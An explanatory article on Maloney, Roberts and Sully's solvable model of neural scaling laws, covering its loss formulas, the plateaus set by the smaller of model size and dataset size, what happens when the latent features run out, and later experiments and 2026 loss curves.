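# Where power-law scaling ends in Maloney, Roberts and Sully's solvable model of neural scaling laws

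## The scaling laws and the model built to explain them

Neural scaling laws describe how the error of a machine-learning model falls as the model grows or as it trains on more data. For large language models the fall roughly follows a power law: each doubling of a resource multiplies the error by the same factor, a little below one. Researchers found these laws by measurement, which leaves open what happens beyond the range they measured. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (October 2022), the physicists Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully asked whether the power laws can fail and how the error would then change. They built an artificial learning problem that shows the same power laws and that they could solve with pencil and paper.

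Maloney was then at McGill University, Roberts at MIT and the software company Salesforce, and Sully at the University of British Columbia and the AI company Anthropic. Two months before the paper came out, Roberts listed the questions the three wanted to answer in a slide talk with the same title, *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Roberts, 2022): which properties of data lead to scaling laws, which networks then show them, by what mechanism, and whether the laws break down.

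Maloney does not appear to have said more in public about where scaling ends. He moved to Syracuse University in autumn 2024, according to the university's *Alexander Maloney Named Inaugural Walters Endowed Professor for Quantum Science* (2024), and the Simons Foundation lists him among the principal investigators of a collaboration on how neural networks learn and scale. Roberts went to OpenAI. A podcast summary, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, reports his view that new ideas will balance the emphasis on scaling as scaling "asymptotes economically". This economic limit is different from the one in the 2022 paper, which concerns the data.

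### The formula of 2020

The measurements that the three physicists set out to explain came from OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The training text ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One formula fitted nearly all the results:

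L(N,T) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_T) + T_c/T]^α_T

L is the test loss, the model's average error on text it did not train on. For language models this is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model assigned low probability to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters and T is the number of training tokens. The constants N_c and T_c depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents matter more, and their fitted values are α_N = 0.076 and α_T = 0.103.

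Kaplan and colleagues chose this form so that it reduces to a simple power law in either resource when the other is unlimited. With unlimited data, the term T_c/T vanishes and leaves (N_c/N)^α_N, while with an unlimited model size only (T_c/T)^α_T remains. If one resource grows while the other stays fixed, the fixed one's term remains and the loss levels off. The formula treats N and T unequally because they also wanted the harm from overfitting to shrink as 1/T in large datasets. They admitted that this requirement had much weaker theoretical support, and justified the formula by the quality of its fit.

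If both resources grow together, with N proportional to T^(α_T/α_N), the two terms in the bracket shrink at the same rate and the loss falls towards zero as T^(−α_T). The formula contains no size at which this decline stops. With the fitted exponents, doubling the data and making the model 2.6 times larger lowers the loss by about 7 percent. Halving the loss takes roughly 840 times the data and 9,100 times the parameters.

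Kaplan and colleagues knew that this could not be literally true. Natural language has some entropy, meaning that even a perfect predictor could not always name the next word, so the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. They saw no sign of this flattening in their experiments. Maloney, Roberts and Sully study a different way for the power law to end, in which the learnable structure of the data runs out. Their artificial problem has no entropy floor, because a learner with full information could predict every test label exactly.

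Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind later trained models for longer and on more data, and found equal exponents for model size and data. The solvable model likewise has a single exponent α for both.

### Covariance and spectrum

The explanation begins with the covariance matrix of the data. For example, if each photograph in a collection has only two pixels, we can subtract from each pixel its average brightness over the collection. The variance of a pixel is then the average of its squared value, and the covariance of the two pixels is the average of their product. If each pixel has variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, then when one is brighter than average, the other usually is too. The covariance matrix is the two-by-two table of these numbers, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere.

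The two pixels carry overlapping information. We can replace them with two uncorrelated quantities, overall brightness (the sum of the pixels divided by √2) and contrast (their difference divided by √2). Brightness has variance 1.8 and contrast has variance 0.2, so recording only the brightness of these photographs would keep 90 percent of the variance. These two variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The spectrum of the data is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest.

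Real images have thousands of pixels and as many eigenvalues. Statisticians often hope to find a gap in the list, with a few large eigenvalues before it and a mass of small ones after it that they can discard as noise. In images and text Maloney, Roberts and Sully found no gap, only a long stretch in which the eigenvalues fall approximately as a power of their rank I:

λ_I = λ_+ / I^(1+α)

where λ_+ is the largest eigenvalue and α is a positive number. For α = 1 the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, times the largest. In a long list of this kind the first ten directions hold about 94 percent of the variance and the first hundred about 99.4 percent. Ten times as many directions leave a tenth of the remainder. For other values of α, the variance left over falls as the number of directions to the power −α. The authors write the exponent as 1+α because α itself turns up again as the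 exponent of the test loss.

### Building the model

Each example in the model starts from M latent features, hidden quantities x_1 to x_M. Maloney, Roberts and Sully draw each x_I independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance λ_+/I^(1+α). This power law is an assumption about the data, so the model can show what follows from it but cannot explain why images or language should have it. The analysis first assumes that M is far larger than both N and T.

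Every example also has a label, the number that the learner must predict:

y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_M x_M

The authors draw the weights w_I at random once and then use the same weights for all examples. The learner has access to neither the weights nor the latent features. It works instead from N features, each of them a random mixture of all the latent ones:

φ_j = u_j1 x_1 + u_j2 x_2 + … + u_jM x_M, for j = 1 to N

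The mixing weights u are also random and stay fixed during training. The learner's prediction is a weighted sum of its features, z = θ_1 φ_1 + … + θ_N φ_N, and training adjusts only the coefficients θ, so N is both the number of features and the number of trained parameters.

Training consists of ridge regression on T examples. Ridge regression picks the θ that minimise the squared error on the training labels plus a penalty, the ridge parameter γ times the sum of the squared θ. Without a penalty, a learner with few examples tends to fit their accidents. (Kaplan and colleagues guarded against the same danger by stopping training once the test loss no longer fell.) The authors can also add label noise, an independent random error on each training label. The best θ then have an exact formula:

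θ* = (y + ε) φᵀ (γI + φφᵀ)⁻¹

with φ the table of N features for T examples, y the row of training labels, ε the noise and I here the identity matrix. To get the test loss, the authors draw new examples and take half the average squared gap between prediction and true label.

All this still depends on the particular random numbers drawn, so the last step is to average over them with random matrix theory, the mathematics of large tables of random numbers. This works well when N and T are large and loses accuracy when they are below about ten. Maloney, Roberts and Sully obtained their explicit formula for the test loss in the ridgeless limit, where γ goes to zero. *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory* (Zhang, 2024) later solved the same model for general nonzero γ.

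The label depends on all M latent features, so there is always more to learn until N and T reach M. If it depended on only the first hundred, a learner with a few hundred features and examples could finish the task, and adding more of either would not help. Maloney, Roberts and Sully had language models in mind. A language model trains by predicting the text itself, so a richer body of text also makes the task harder.

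The model mixes latent features linearly because nonlinear functions would make the averages much harder to calculate. A real network receives N_in raw values, such as pixels, and can compute more than N_in features from them. It needs a nonlinear function to do so usefully, because any number of linear mixtures of N_in values still contains at most N_in independent quantities. Maloney, Roberts and Sully instead started from a latent space larger than N and mapped it linearly down to N features. In simulations with M = 5,000, they checked that the features have the right kind of spectrum, a power law whose length depends on the smaller of N and T. The model therefore assumes from the start a long power law that a real network has to produce from a limited input.

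N also counts different things in the two cases. In the model it counts features, whereas Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, and a network layer with N_in inputs and N outputs has N × N_in parameters but only N features. Maloney, Roberts and Sully respond with a known result about extremely wide networks, the neural tangent kernel. Training such a network by small successive corrections amounts to linear regression with one feature per parameter, where each feature is the rate at which the output changes with that parameter. This doesn't hold for networks of ordinary width, because their features change during training. Since the model reproduces the scaling laws with fixed features, they think feature learning is probably not essential to those laws. This is suggestive at best, because two systems can produce the same curve for different reasons.

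### Why simpler models fail

In an appendix, Maloney, Roberts and Sully consider whether the problem needs both latent features and a separate set of learner's features. They drop the distinction and try plain linear regression, in which the learner works directly with the N quantities that make up the label.

Suppose first that the spectrum is flat, with all N eigenvalues equal. In the ridgeless limit and without label noise, the test loss is proportional to 1 − T/N until T reaches N, and zero after that. The loss falls linearly because each new example adds one direction, and every direction reduces the loss by the same amount. Label noise adds a spike at T = N, where the learner has just enough freedom to fit the noise exactly, but it does not produce a power law either. Roberts made the same point in the talk, saying that images and text can show scaling laws but Gaussian noise does not.

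Giving the data a power-law spectrum fixes part of this, because the loss now falls as T^(−α) while T is much smaller than N. Once T passes N, however, the learner sees every quantity that the label depends on and has enough examples to work out all the weights. Only the effect of label noise remains, and it fades as T grows. The loss therefore never plateaus, whereas the loss of a language model of fixed size does as its data keeps growing. The effect of increasing N is also wrong. When N is well below T, the loss from label noise rises in proportion to N, so a larger learner does worse.

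The fault lies in using one number for the features in both the learner and the label, so the task grows along with the model. By keeping M separate from N, Maloney, Roberts and Sully can enlarge the learner while the task stays the same, and their simulations then show both the power law and the plateau.

### Training without a compute budget

Because ridge regression has an exact solution, Maloney, Roberts and Sully can directly calculate the parameters that unlimited training would reach. Their results therefore do not depend on the details of any training algorithm, but they also cannot cover another law that Kaplan and colleagues measured for models limited by computation. In that law, the loss fell as C^(−0.050) when each compute budget C was divided in the best way between a larger model and more training.

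Much of the practical advice of 2020 came from the work on compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the recommendation was to increase model size as C^0.73 and data only as about C^0.27, where C is compute, and that this led to large models such as GPT-3. The solvable model cannot be used to test such advice, because the only limits in it are the numbers of features and examples.

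## Why the smaller of model size and dataset size sets the limit

The solvable model yields an exact formula for the levelling-off that Kaplan and colleagues measured. In the ridgeless limit and without label noise, Maloney, Roberts and Sully found that a learner with fewer features than examples has the test loss

L(N,T) = (σ_w²/2M) × Δ(N) / (1 − N/T), for N < T

For N > T, the same formula holds with N and T exchanged. In the first factor, σ_w²/M is the variance of each weight w_I in the label, and the 2 comes from defining the loss as half the average squared error. Δ(N) produces the power law and the plateau, while the denominator produces a spike where N equals T.

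### The variance that the learner misses

Δ(N) is the solution of the equation

λ_1/(Δ + Nλ_1) + λ_2/(Δ + Nλ_2) + … + λ_M/(Δ + Nλ_M) = 1

where λ_I is again the variance of latent feature I. Multiplying both sides by N turns each term into a fraction between 0 and 1, and the fractions add up to N. Each fraction, Nλ_I/(Δ + Nλ_I), is the share of one latent feature that N random mixtures capture. It is close to 1 for features with a variance far above Δ/N and close to 0 for those far below. The missed share of feature I is Δ/(Δ + Nλ_I). If we multiply each missed share by the variance λ_I and add up the results, the equation gives exactly Δ. So Δ(N) is the latent variance that the learner misses because it has too few features. Δ(T), from the same equation with T in place of N, is the variance it misses because it has too few examples.

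This much holds for any spectrum. For a power-law spectrum and a very large M, the solution is approximately

Δ(N) = k λ_+ N^(−α), with k = [(π/(1+α)) / sin(π/(1+α))]^(1+α)

For α = 1, a learner that could select the N largest latent features would leave a variance of about λ_+/N unexplained. The constant k is about 2.47 in this case, so random mixtures leave roughly two and a half times as much unexplained, with the same exponent.

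When T is much larger than N, the denominator is close to 1 and the loss plateaus at (σ_w²/2M) × Δ(N). More examples improve the estimates of the N coefficients but cannot add the latent directions that the features leave out. When N is much larger than T, the loss plateaus at the level set by Δ(T), because T examples do not contain enough information to learn more directions, even if the features could represent them.

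Enoch and Dohmatob's *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) describes a very different model with a similar limit. The model predicts each word from the one before it, using a fixed random code of limited width for every word. More text removes the error from chance variation in the word counts, but the error from the narrow code can remain however much text there is.

### Why features and examples are interchangeable

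The N × T table φ of training features is the product of two tables of Gaussian random numbers, the N × M mixing weights u and the M × T latent features x. Transposing φ gives a T × N table in which the latent features act as mixing weights and the mixing weights act as data, so it could equally belong to a learner with T features and N examples. Maloney, Roberts and Sully therefore averaged over the random numbers for N < T and obtained the result for N > T by substitution.

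One difference between the two tables is that the latent features have power-law variances, while the mixing weights all have the same variance. In Zhang's solution, however, the average loss depends on these two spectra only through their product, which is the same in either order. The symmetry therefore holds for every value of the ridge parameter. Label noise breaks the symmetry because it adds an error to each example and has no counterpart among the features.

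### The spike at N = T

At N = T the ridgeless loss is infinite. As in plain linear regression, the model then has just enough parameters to fit the training labels exactly. An exact fit is harmful here even without label noise, because the labels also depend on latent directions that the features miss, and the model sees that dependence as noise. Fitting this noise exactly requires very large coefficients, which make predictions for new examples very inaccurate. With many more features than examples, there are many perfect fits, and the ridgeless limit selects the one with the smallest coefficients, which harms predictions much less.

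The result is a double descent curve. For α = 1 and a fixed T, the loss falls until N = T/2, rises to the spike at N = T, and then falls again towards the plateau. The loss at N = T/2 is four times the plateau value, and every learner with more than 4T/3 features has a lower loss than that.

A well-chosen ridge parameter removes the spike, and the loss then falls steadily as either resource grows. Maloney, Roberts and Sully had no exact solution for this case, so they proposed a simple form:

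L(N,T) = L_0 (1/N + 1/T)^α, with L_0 = kλ_+σ_w²/2M

This is the 2020 formula with one exponent instead of two and with N_c equal to T_c. The constant L_0 comes from the ridgeless solution. Maloney, Roberts and Sully tested both formulas by generating artificial datasets, solving the regression and measuring the loss on new examples. With M = 6,000 and α = 1, the ridgeless simulations closely matched the exact formula, whether T varied at fixed N or N varied at fixed T. With a tuned ridge parameter, the simulations followed the proposed formula until N came near M, where the formula needs a correction.

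The table gives the loss for N = 1,000, α = 1 and a very large M, in units of L_0.

| Examples T | Ridgeless | Tuned ridge parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0111 | 0.011 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 0.002 |
| 2,000 | 0.002 | 0.0015 |
| 10,000 | 0.00111 | 0.0011 |
| unlimited | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With the model size N fixed at 1,000 and the ridge parameter tuned, increasing the dataset from 100 to 1,000 examples divides the loss by 5.5, but increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 divides the loss by only 1.8. Adding more examples beyond that can reduce the loss by at most another 9 percent. If N also rises to 10,000, the loss at 10,000 examples is 0.0002, a tenth of its value when both were 1,000.

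### The exact solution for any ridge parameter

Zhang's solution shows how good the proposed form is. The best achievable loss is approximately L_0 (1/N + 1/T)^α multiplied by

((1+ν)/2)^(1+α) × (2+α) / (1 + (1+α)ν)

where ν = √(1 − 4ωNT/(N+T)²) and ω = (α−1)(α+2)/(α(α+1)). This factor equals 1 when α = 1, the value in the simulations above. It also approaches 1 when one resource is much larger than the other, so the plateaus stay where they were. The largest correction is at N = T, where the factor is about 0.72 for α = 2 and 1.09 for α = 1/2. There the form of 2022 puts the loss roughly 40 percent too high for α = 2 and 9 percent too low for α = 1/2. Since the factor depends only on α and the ratio of N to T, it doesn't change the exponent when both grow in proportion.

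The best ridge parameter follows a scaling law too, roughly (1/N + 1/T)^(α−1). It is constant for α = 1 and grows with N and T for smaller α. For α = 1/2, raising N and T tenfold makes the best ridge parameter about 3.2 times larger. Its weight per example still falls, because the penalty is added to the squared error summed over all examples. Zhang suggests that such a rule could save practitioners from retuning every time they scale up, if real models behave similarly. Too large a ridge parameter raises the loss at every model size, while one that is too small raises it substantially only near N = T.

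### Growing both in proportion

Maloney, Roberts and Sully conclude that the number of features N should grow in proportion to the number of examples T. Each new example carries information about roughly one more latent direction, and the learner needs one more feature to represent it. Suppose training compute C is proportional to N × T, as it is for a language model trained on each token once. For a fixed C, the sum 1/N + 1/T is proportional to N + T, which is smallest when N = T, so both should grow as the square root of C.

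This differs from the advice of 2020, which was to increase model size faster than dataset size. It agrees with what Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022, when they trained the language model Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives their recommended ratio as about 20 tokens per parameter. Some developers have since used about 2,000 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. This brings their models closer to the plateau set by model size.

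The agreement with Chinchilla is weaker evidence for the symmetry than it looks, because slightly unequal exponents also lead to a nearly equal split, as Sous and Winer (2026) point out in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*. For example, if the loss were the sum of N^(−0.35) and T^(−0.30), the best model size would grow as C^0.46, which is hard to tell from C^0.5 in practice.

### Rare features and training time

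In the solvable model, every example contains every latent feature. Text is different, since most documents never mention a given rare disease. Sous and Winer changed the model so that latent feature j is zero except with probability j^(−(1+α₁)). When α₁ is positive, T examples contain only about T^(1/(1+α₁)) different latent features, and the learner cannot find the weight of a feature that never occurs in them. The exponent for data is then smaller than the exponent for model size by a factor of 1+α₁.

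In Sous and Winer's main simulations, α₁ was 1, and the predicted exponents were 2.3 for model size and 1.15 for data. The spike also moves to where N equals the number of latent features that have occurred at least once, about 180 for 10,000 examples. The best split of a compute budget shifts towards data. When they added a nonlinear function to the features, the loss on sparse data still fell more slowly with dataset size than with model size, with exponents of about 1.2 and 1.5. The plateaus remain after all these changes, so they don't depend on the symmetry between model size and dataset size.

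The solvable model treats training time as unlimited. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a random-feature model by gradient descent, the method used to train real networks. They derived different exponents for training time and model size, and concluded that the number of steps should grow faster than the number of parameters. This doesn't contradict the symmetry between N and T, but it can make that symmetry hard to observe. If every training step uses fresh text, more steps also mean more data, so an experiment cannot easily separate the effects of training time and dataset size.

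The 2022 model uses a tuned ridge parameter in place of the early stopping used by Kaplan and colleagues. In *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026) analysed early stopping when every training step includes random noise. The noise accumulates, so the test loss reaches a minimum and then rises. The best time to stop depends on the strength of the noise and on α, but not on the number of features or examples. At that time, the loss falls with data as T^(−α/(1+α)), apart from a correction for the finite number of features. For α = 1 this is T^(−1/2), compared with T^(−1) in the solvable model. The label in their set-up depends on exactly the features that the learner has, so the result does not directly test the symmetry, but it suggests that the exponent for data can depend on how training ends.

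### Language models on a fixed dataset

The most direct test of the plateau is to fix the dataset and keep enlarging the model. Kim and colleagues did this with 200 million tokens of web text and models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They let the models read the text several times. With the usual settings the largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters, and the best loss was 3.75. They then tuned the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters much like the ridge parameter, together with the learning rate and the number of passes. The larger models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With it, the loss fell steadily with size and fitted

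L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. The plateau is 3.43, and estimates of it varied by at most 0.02 when they repeated the training with different random seeds.

The exponent of 1.02 is far larger than the exponents of 2020, but it is close to the value of 1 expected from the solvable model when N is much larger than T. In that case, L_0 (1/N + 1/T)^α is close to L_0 T^(−α) (1 + αT/N), so the distance to the plateau shrinks as 1/N for every α. The match is encouraging, but the fit uses four model sizes, and other mechanisms could produce the same rate.

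Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four datasets of 100 to 400 million tokens, again with strong weight decay. They used the results to test the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which adds separate terms for model size and data, and so implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. In the experiments, larger models gained more from extra data, as they also do under the form L_0 (1/N + 1/T)^α whenever α is below 1.

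However, Xu and colleagues got the best fit from a law with unequal exponents, α for model size and α/(1+α) for data. Its typical error was 0.008, compared with 0.027 for the additive formula. Sous and Winer's model gives the same exponents if the latent features are equally large when they occur and differ only in how often they occur. Rare features are therefore a plausible reason why real text departs from the symmetry.

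The height of the plateau also depends on the training method. Kim and colleagues trained several models independently on the same 200 million tokens and averaged their outputs. They estimated that the loss would fall to 3.17 as the number and size of the models grew without limit, compared with 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size. A measured plateau is therefore an upper bound on the lowest loss the data allows.

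More data lowered the plateau in both sets of experiments, but the two teams' extrapolations differ. Kim and colleagues, who used up to 1.6 billion tokens, fitted the plateau's fall with an exponent of 0.23 to 0.24 and a floor of about 1.9. Xu and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.125 and a floor of about 0.3. Experiments on datasets this small confirm the bottleneck, but they can't establish how far the loss would fall if data and model kept growing together.

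## What happens when the latent features run out

So far, the number of latent features M has been far larger than both N and T. In their detailed analysis, Maloney, Roberts and Sully find that if N is above M and the labels contain no noise, the loss drops to zero as T reaches M. A plateau remains only if N or T stays below M, and this is the ordinary plateau of a learner that is short of one resource. The abstract of their 2022 paper is easy to misread on this point, because they write there that the finite extent of the spectrum's power law makes performance plateau, which sounds as if the loss stalls at M.

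### The fall to zero

Let μ be the smaller of N and T. With a power-law spectrum of M latent features, the variance that the learner misses is approximately

Δ(μ,M) = (λ_+/M^α) × {k[(M/μ)^α − 1] + [2 + α(1 − k)](1 − μ/M)}, for μ < M

and zero once μ exceeds M. The constant k is the same as before, and when M is much larger than μ the formula reduces to the earlier kλ_+μ^(−α). The table gives the missed variance for α = 1 and λ_+ = 1.

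| Smaller resource μ | M = 1,000 | M unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0227 | 0.0247 |
| 500 | 0.0027 | 0.0049 |
| 900 | 0.00033 | 0.0027 |
| 990 | 0.00003 | 0.0025 |

At a tenth of M, the missed variance is only 8 percent below the pure power law. At half of M it is 45 percent below, and at 990 it is about 80 times smaller. The pure power law includes latent features ranked beyond 1,000, so there is always something left to learn, but this model has no features past that rank.

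Close to M, the missed variance is roughly (2+α)λ_M(M − μ), where λ_M is the variance of the smallest latent feature. In the example, λ_M is one millionth, so each missing direction adds about 0.000003 to the missed variance. At μ = 990, a learner misses ten directions, and the next feature or example removes about a tenth of the remaining missed variance. Going from μ = 100 to 101 removes about 80 times more variance, but that is only about 1 percent of what is missed at μ = 100.

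With at least M features, the learner can recover every latent feature of an example. M noiseless labels then give M independent equations for the M unknown weights, which is enough to solve for all of them and bring the loss to exactly zero.

Maloney, Roberts and Sully checked this in simulations with M = 1,000 and α = 1. When N was above M, the loss followed the power law at first and then fell rapidly towards zero as T approached 1,000. When N was below M, the loss levelled off as usual. Tuning the ridge parameter made little difference to the fall, because the penalty matters mainly where N and T are close, and here N was much larger than T. The same results hold with N and T exchanged.

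### Label noise and the 1/T law

Real labels are rarely perfect. For N above M and no ridge penalty, label noise of variance σ_ε² adds the following to the test loss:

(σ_ε²/2) × [α + T/(M − T)], for T < M

(σ_ε²/2) × M/(T − M), for T > M

Both expressions become infinite at T = M, a spike like the one in plain linear regression. Beyond M, the loss is only the second expression, which falls as 1/T for large T. It doesn't depend on N or α, so making the model larger no longer helps. The model already has every direction it needs, and more examples only average out the errors in a fixed number of weights.

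To test these formulas, Maloney, Roberts and Sully used α = 2.33, M = 1,000 and a noise variance of 10^(−8), about a hundred-thousandth of the variance of the labels. Even this small amount of noise hides the fall to zero. According to the formulas, noise already accounts for half of the ridgeless loss at about T = 120 when N is very large. Tuning the ridge parameter removes the spike at T = M, and the simulated loss then passes from the T^(−2.33) law to the T^(−1) law. For the tuned case they have only an interpolating formula, and they describe its shape near T = M as ad hoc.

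When the power law ends, the loss starts to fall more slowly with added data if α is above 1, and faster if α is below 1. With α = 2.33, ten times the data first divides the loss by about 210, but only by 10 beyond M. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for data, 0.103, ten times the data lowers the loss by about 21 percent. If a language model with this exponent ran out of latent features in the same way, the part of its loss that more data can remove would suddenly start to fall faster, by 90 percent for every tenfold increase in data.

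Maloney, Roberts and Sully doubt that the 1/T law carries over to text. The law requires the noise in each label to be independent of the noise in the others, and they do not find it obvious that this assumption suits models that learn by predicting their own data. In text, the unpredictable part of a label is the writer's choice of word, which influences the words that follow.

### How M could be measured

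For N and T below M and a tuned ridge parameter, Maloney, Roberts and Sully proposed a corrected version of their formula for the loss:

L(N,T) = L_0 [(1/N + 1/T)^α − 1/M^α]

The corrected formula, which includes M, continued to fit their simulations as N approached M, where the version without M predicted too high a loss. Since the 2020 formula contains no M and fits language models well, Maloney, Roberts and Sully inferred that language models had not yet come near their M. They asked experimenters to fit the corrected formula to larger models to measure M for language, which would indicate how much further power-law gains could go.

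The correction fails when N and T approach M together. At N = T = M, it gives a loss of L_0(2^α − 1)/M^α, even though a learner can then solve the problem exactly if the labels have no noise. Developers who enlarge the model and the dataset in proportion would move toward this case.

A more serious difficulty is that a fit to the loss alone can't separate the M term from the irreducible loss, which comes from the entropy of text. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula includes the irreducible loss as a constant E, which raises the whole curve. The M term is also a constant, but it lowers the curve, so the fit determines only E − L_0/M^α. If the fitted constant is 1.7, for example, the entropy might be 1.7 and M unlimited, or the entropy might be 1.9 and a finite M might lower the curve by 0.2. Separating the two would require an independent estimate of the entropy. Kim and colleagues extrapolated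 a floor of about 1.9 and Xu and colleagues one of about 0.3, and these are too far apart to provide that estimate.

The M term need not be small. With α = 0.1, close to the exponents reported in 2020, and an unlimited number of features, a finite M lowers the learnable part of the loss by nearly half when T is a thousandth of M, and by about a quarter when T is a millionth of M. But the absolute reduction is almost constant over this range, so it is easy to mistake for a lower entropy.

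Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving the irreducible loss out of a fit can underestimate the exponents by more than a factor of two. A finite M would have the opposite effect, because it subtracts a constant from the power law, which makes the curve steeper on a logarithmic plot.

A change of slope would be better evidence than a constant, but it can have many causes. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula whose exponents can change any number of times, each time with its own position and sharpness. It extrapolated more accurately than the simpler formulas in the paper's comparison. Fitting such a formula could locate a switch to the 1/T law, but it could not show that the switch happened because the latent features ran out.

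Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found one such bend early in training, when the loss of language models abruptly starts to fall more slowly. The loss curve therefore consists of straight pieces on a log-log plot. They attribute the bend to training dynamics. The data still has plenty of structure left to learn at that stage.

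### Intrinsic dimension

The solvable model requires an M larger than the input dimension, N and T. Measuring how far a dataset can be compressed gives its intrinsic dimension instead, which is usually smaller than the input dimension. For example, photographs of an object on a turntable may have thousands of pixels each, but if only the angle changes, one number is enough to identify a photograph, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

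Maloney, Roberts and Sully therefore checked whether the two quantities are related. They defined the intrinsic dimension by how the average distance from an example to its nearest neighbour shrinks as examples are added. If the examples lie along a line, doubling their number halves this distance. In d dimensions, the distance shrinks as T^(−1/d), where T is the number of examples, so measuring that rate gives d.

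In the paper's artificial data, the distance between neighbouring examples fell as T^(−α/12), which corresponds to an intrinsic dimension of 12/α. For α = 1, doubling the number of examples, T, brought neighbours only about 6 percent closer. Changing the number of latent features, M, made no difference, because the distance between two examples depends mostly on the few features with large variances rather than the thousands with small ones.

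This agrees with Sharma and Kaplan's 2020 argument that a learner predicts well when a new example lies close to one it has seen, so the loss should fall faster in data of lower intrinsic dimension. Intrinsic dimension thus helps predict α, the speed at which the loss falls, but two datasets with the same intrinsic dimension can run out of latent features at very different sizes.

### The loss curves of 2026

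The solvable model assumes that the number of latent features, M, is finite. Language might have a finite M too, or people might keep writing about new things fast enough that no dataset exhausts its latent features. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) still describes the fall of the loss as a straight line on a log-log plot and calls it one of the most important findings in deep learning.

The largest models would be the natural place to look for a bend, and in late 2026 two developers published loss curves that they had kept secret. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki released the company's measurements of log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested before any reinforcement learning on a fixed set of held-out data from OpenAI's own codebase.

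*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to these measurements, which bend sharply in early 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until then and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

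The bend is in the direction the solvable model predicts for α below 1, but it is poor evidence that language models have reached M. Cotra and Denain plot against release date, and neither model size nor dataset size rises steadily with the date. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that clean scaling laws relate parameter count and the amount of data from a fixed distribution to the loss on that same distribution. A developer that changes its mix of training data also changes the latent features, and may change M. OpenAI's test on its own code is also a different task from predicting more of the training text.

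gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation for the timing in a comment in *gw's Shortform* on the discussion site LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it had not been able to exploit before. gw does not claim certainty, but offers this as the explanation to prefer unless a better one appears. Measurement may also play a part. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures do not allow for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, and notes that the held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

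Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The loss of Anthropic's models also falls over time. A Chinese news article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports a large further drop for an unreleased model from November. It also reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, in many cases far less. Computing power is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the decline, and better data and methods probably account for much of it.

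The two curves are evidence against a general plateau. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, drew this conclusion from OpenAI's data on the day the data appeared. But a test for M would need many models trained by the same method on growing samples of the same data, with the loss plotted against N and T.

### Other origins of the power law

M marks the end of scaling only if scaling comes from a long power-law spectrum. Two papers from 2026 give reasons to question whether it does for language.

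Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, explain the fall of the loss by the distance over which a model can use earlier words. Words that stand n tokens apart are correlated, but the correlation weakens as n^(−β). In a text of T tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of size about T^(−1/2), so a model can detect only the real ones that are larger. This limits it to distances up to about

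n* = T^(1/(2β))

The next token is easier to predict when more of the preceding text is known. With n preceding tokens, the remaining uncertainty exceeds the entropy of the language by an amount that falls as n^(−γ). Setting n to n* shows that the loss above the entropy falls as T^(−γ/(2β)). If β were 1, a model would need 100 times the data to use context ten times further back.

Both exponents are properties of the text, so the theory has no free parameter to fit to the loss curve. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from how a well-trained model's predictions improve with context, and β from correlations counted in the text. Their estimate of γ was 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, and 0.265 for a set of Wikipedia articles. They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the loss fell at close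 to the predicted rates.

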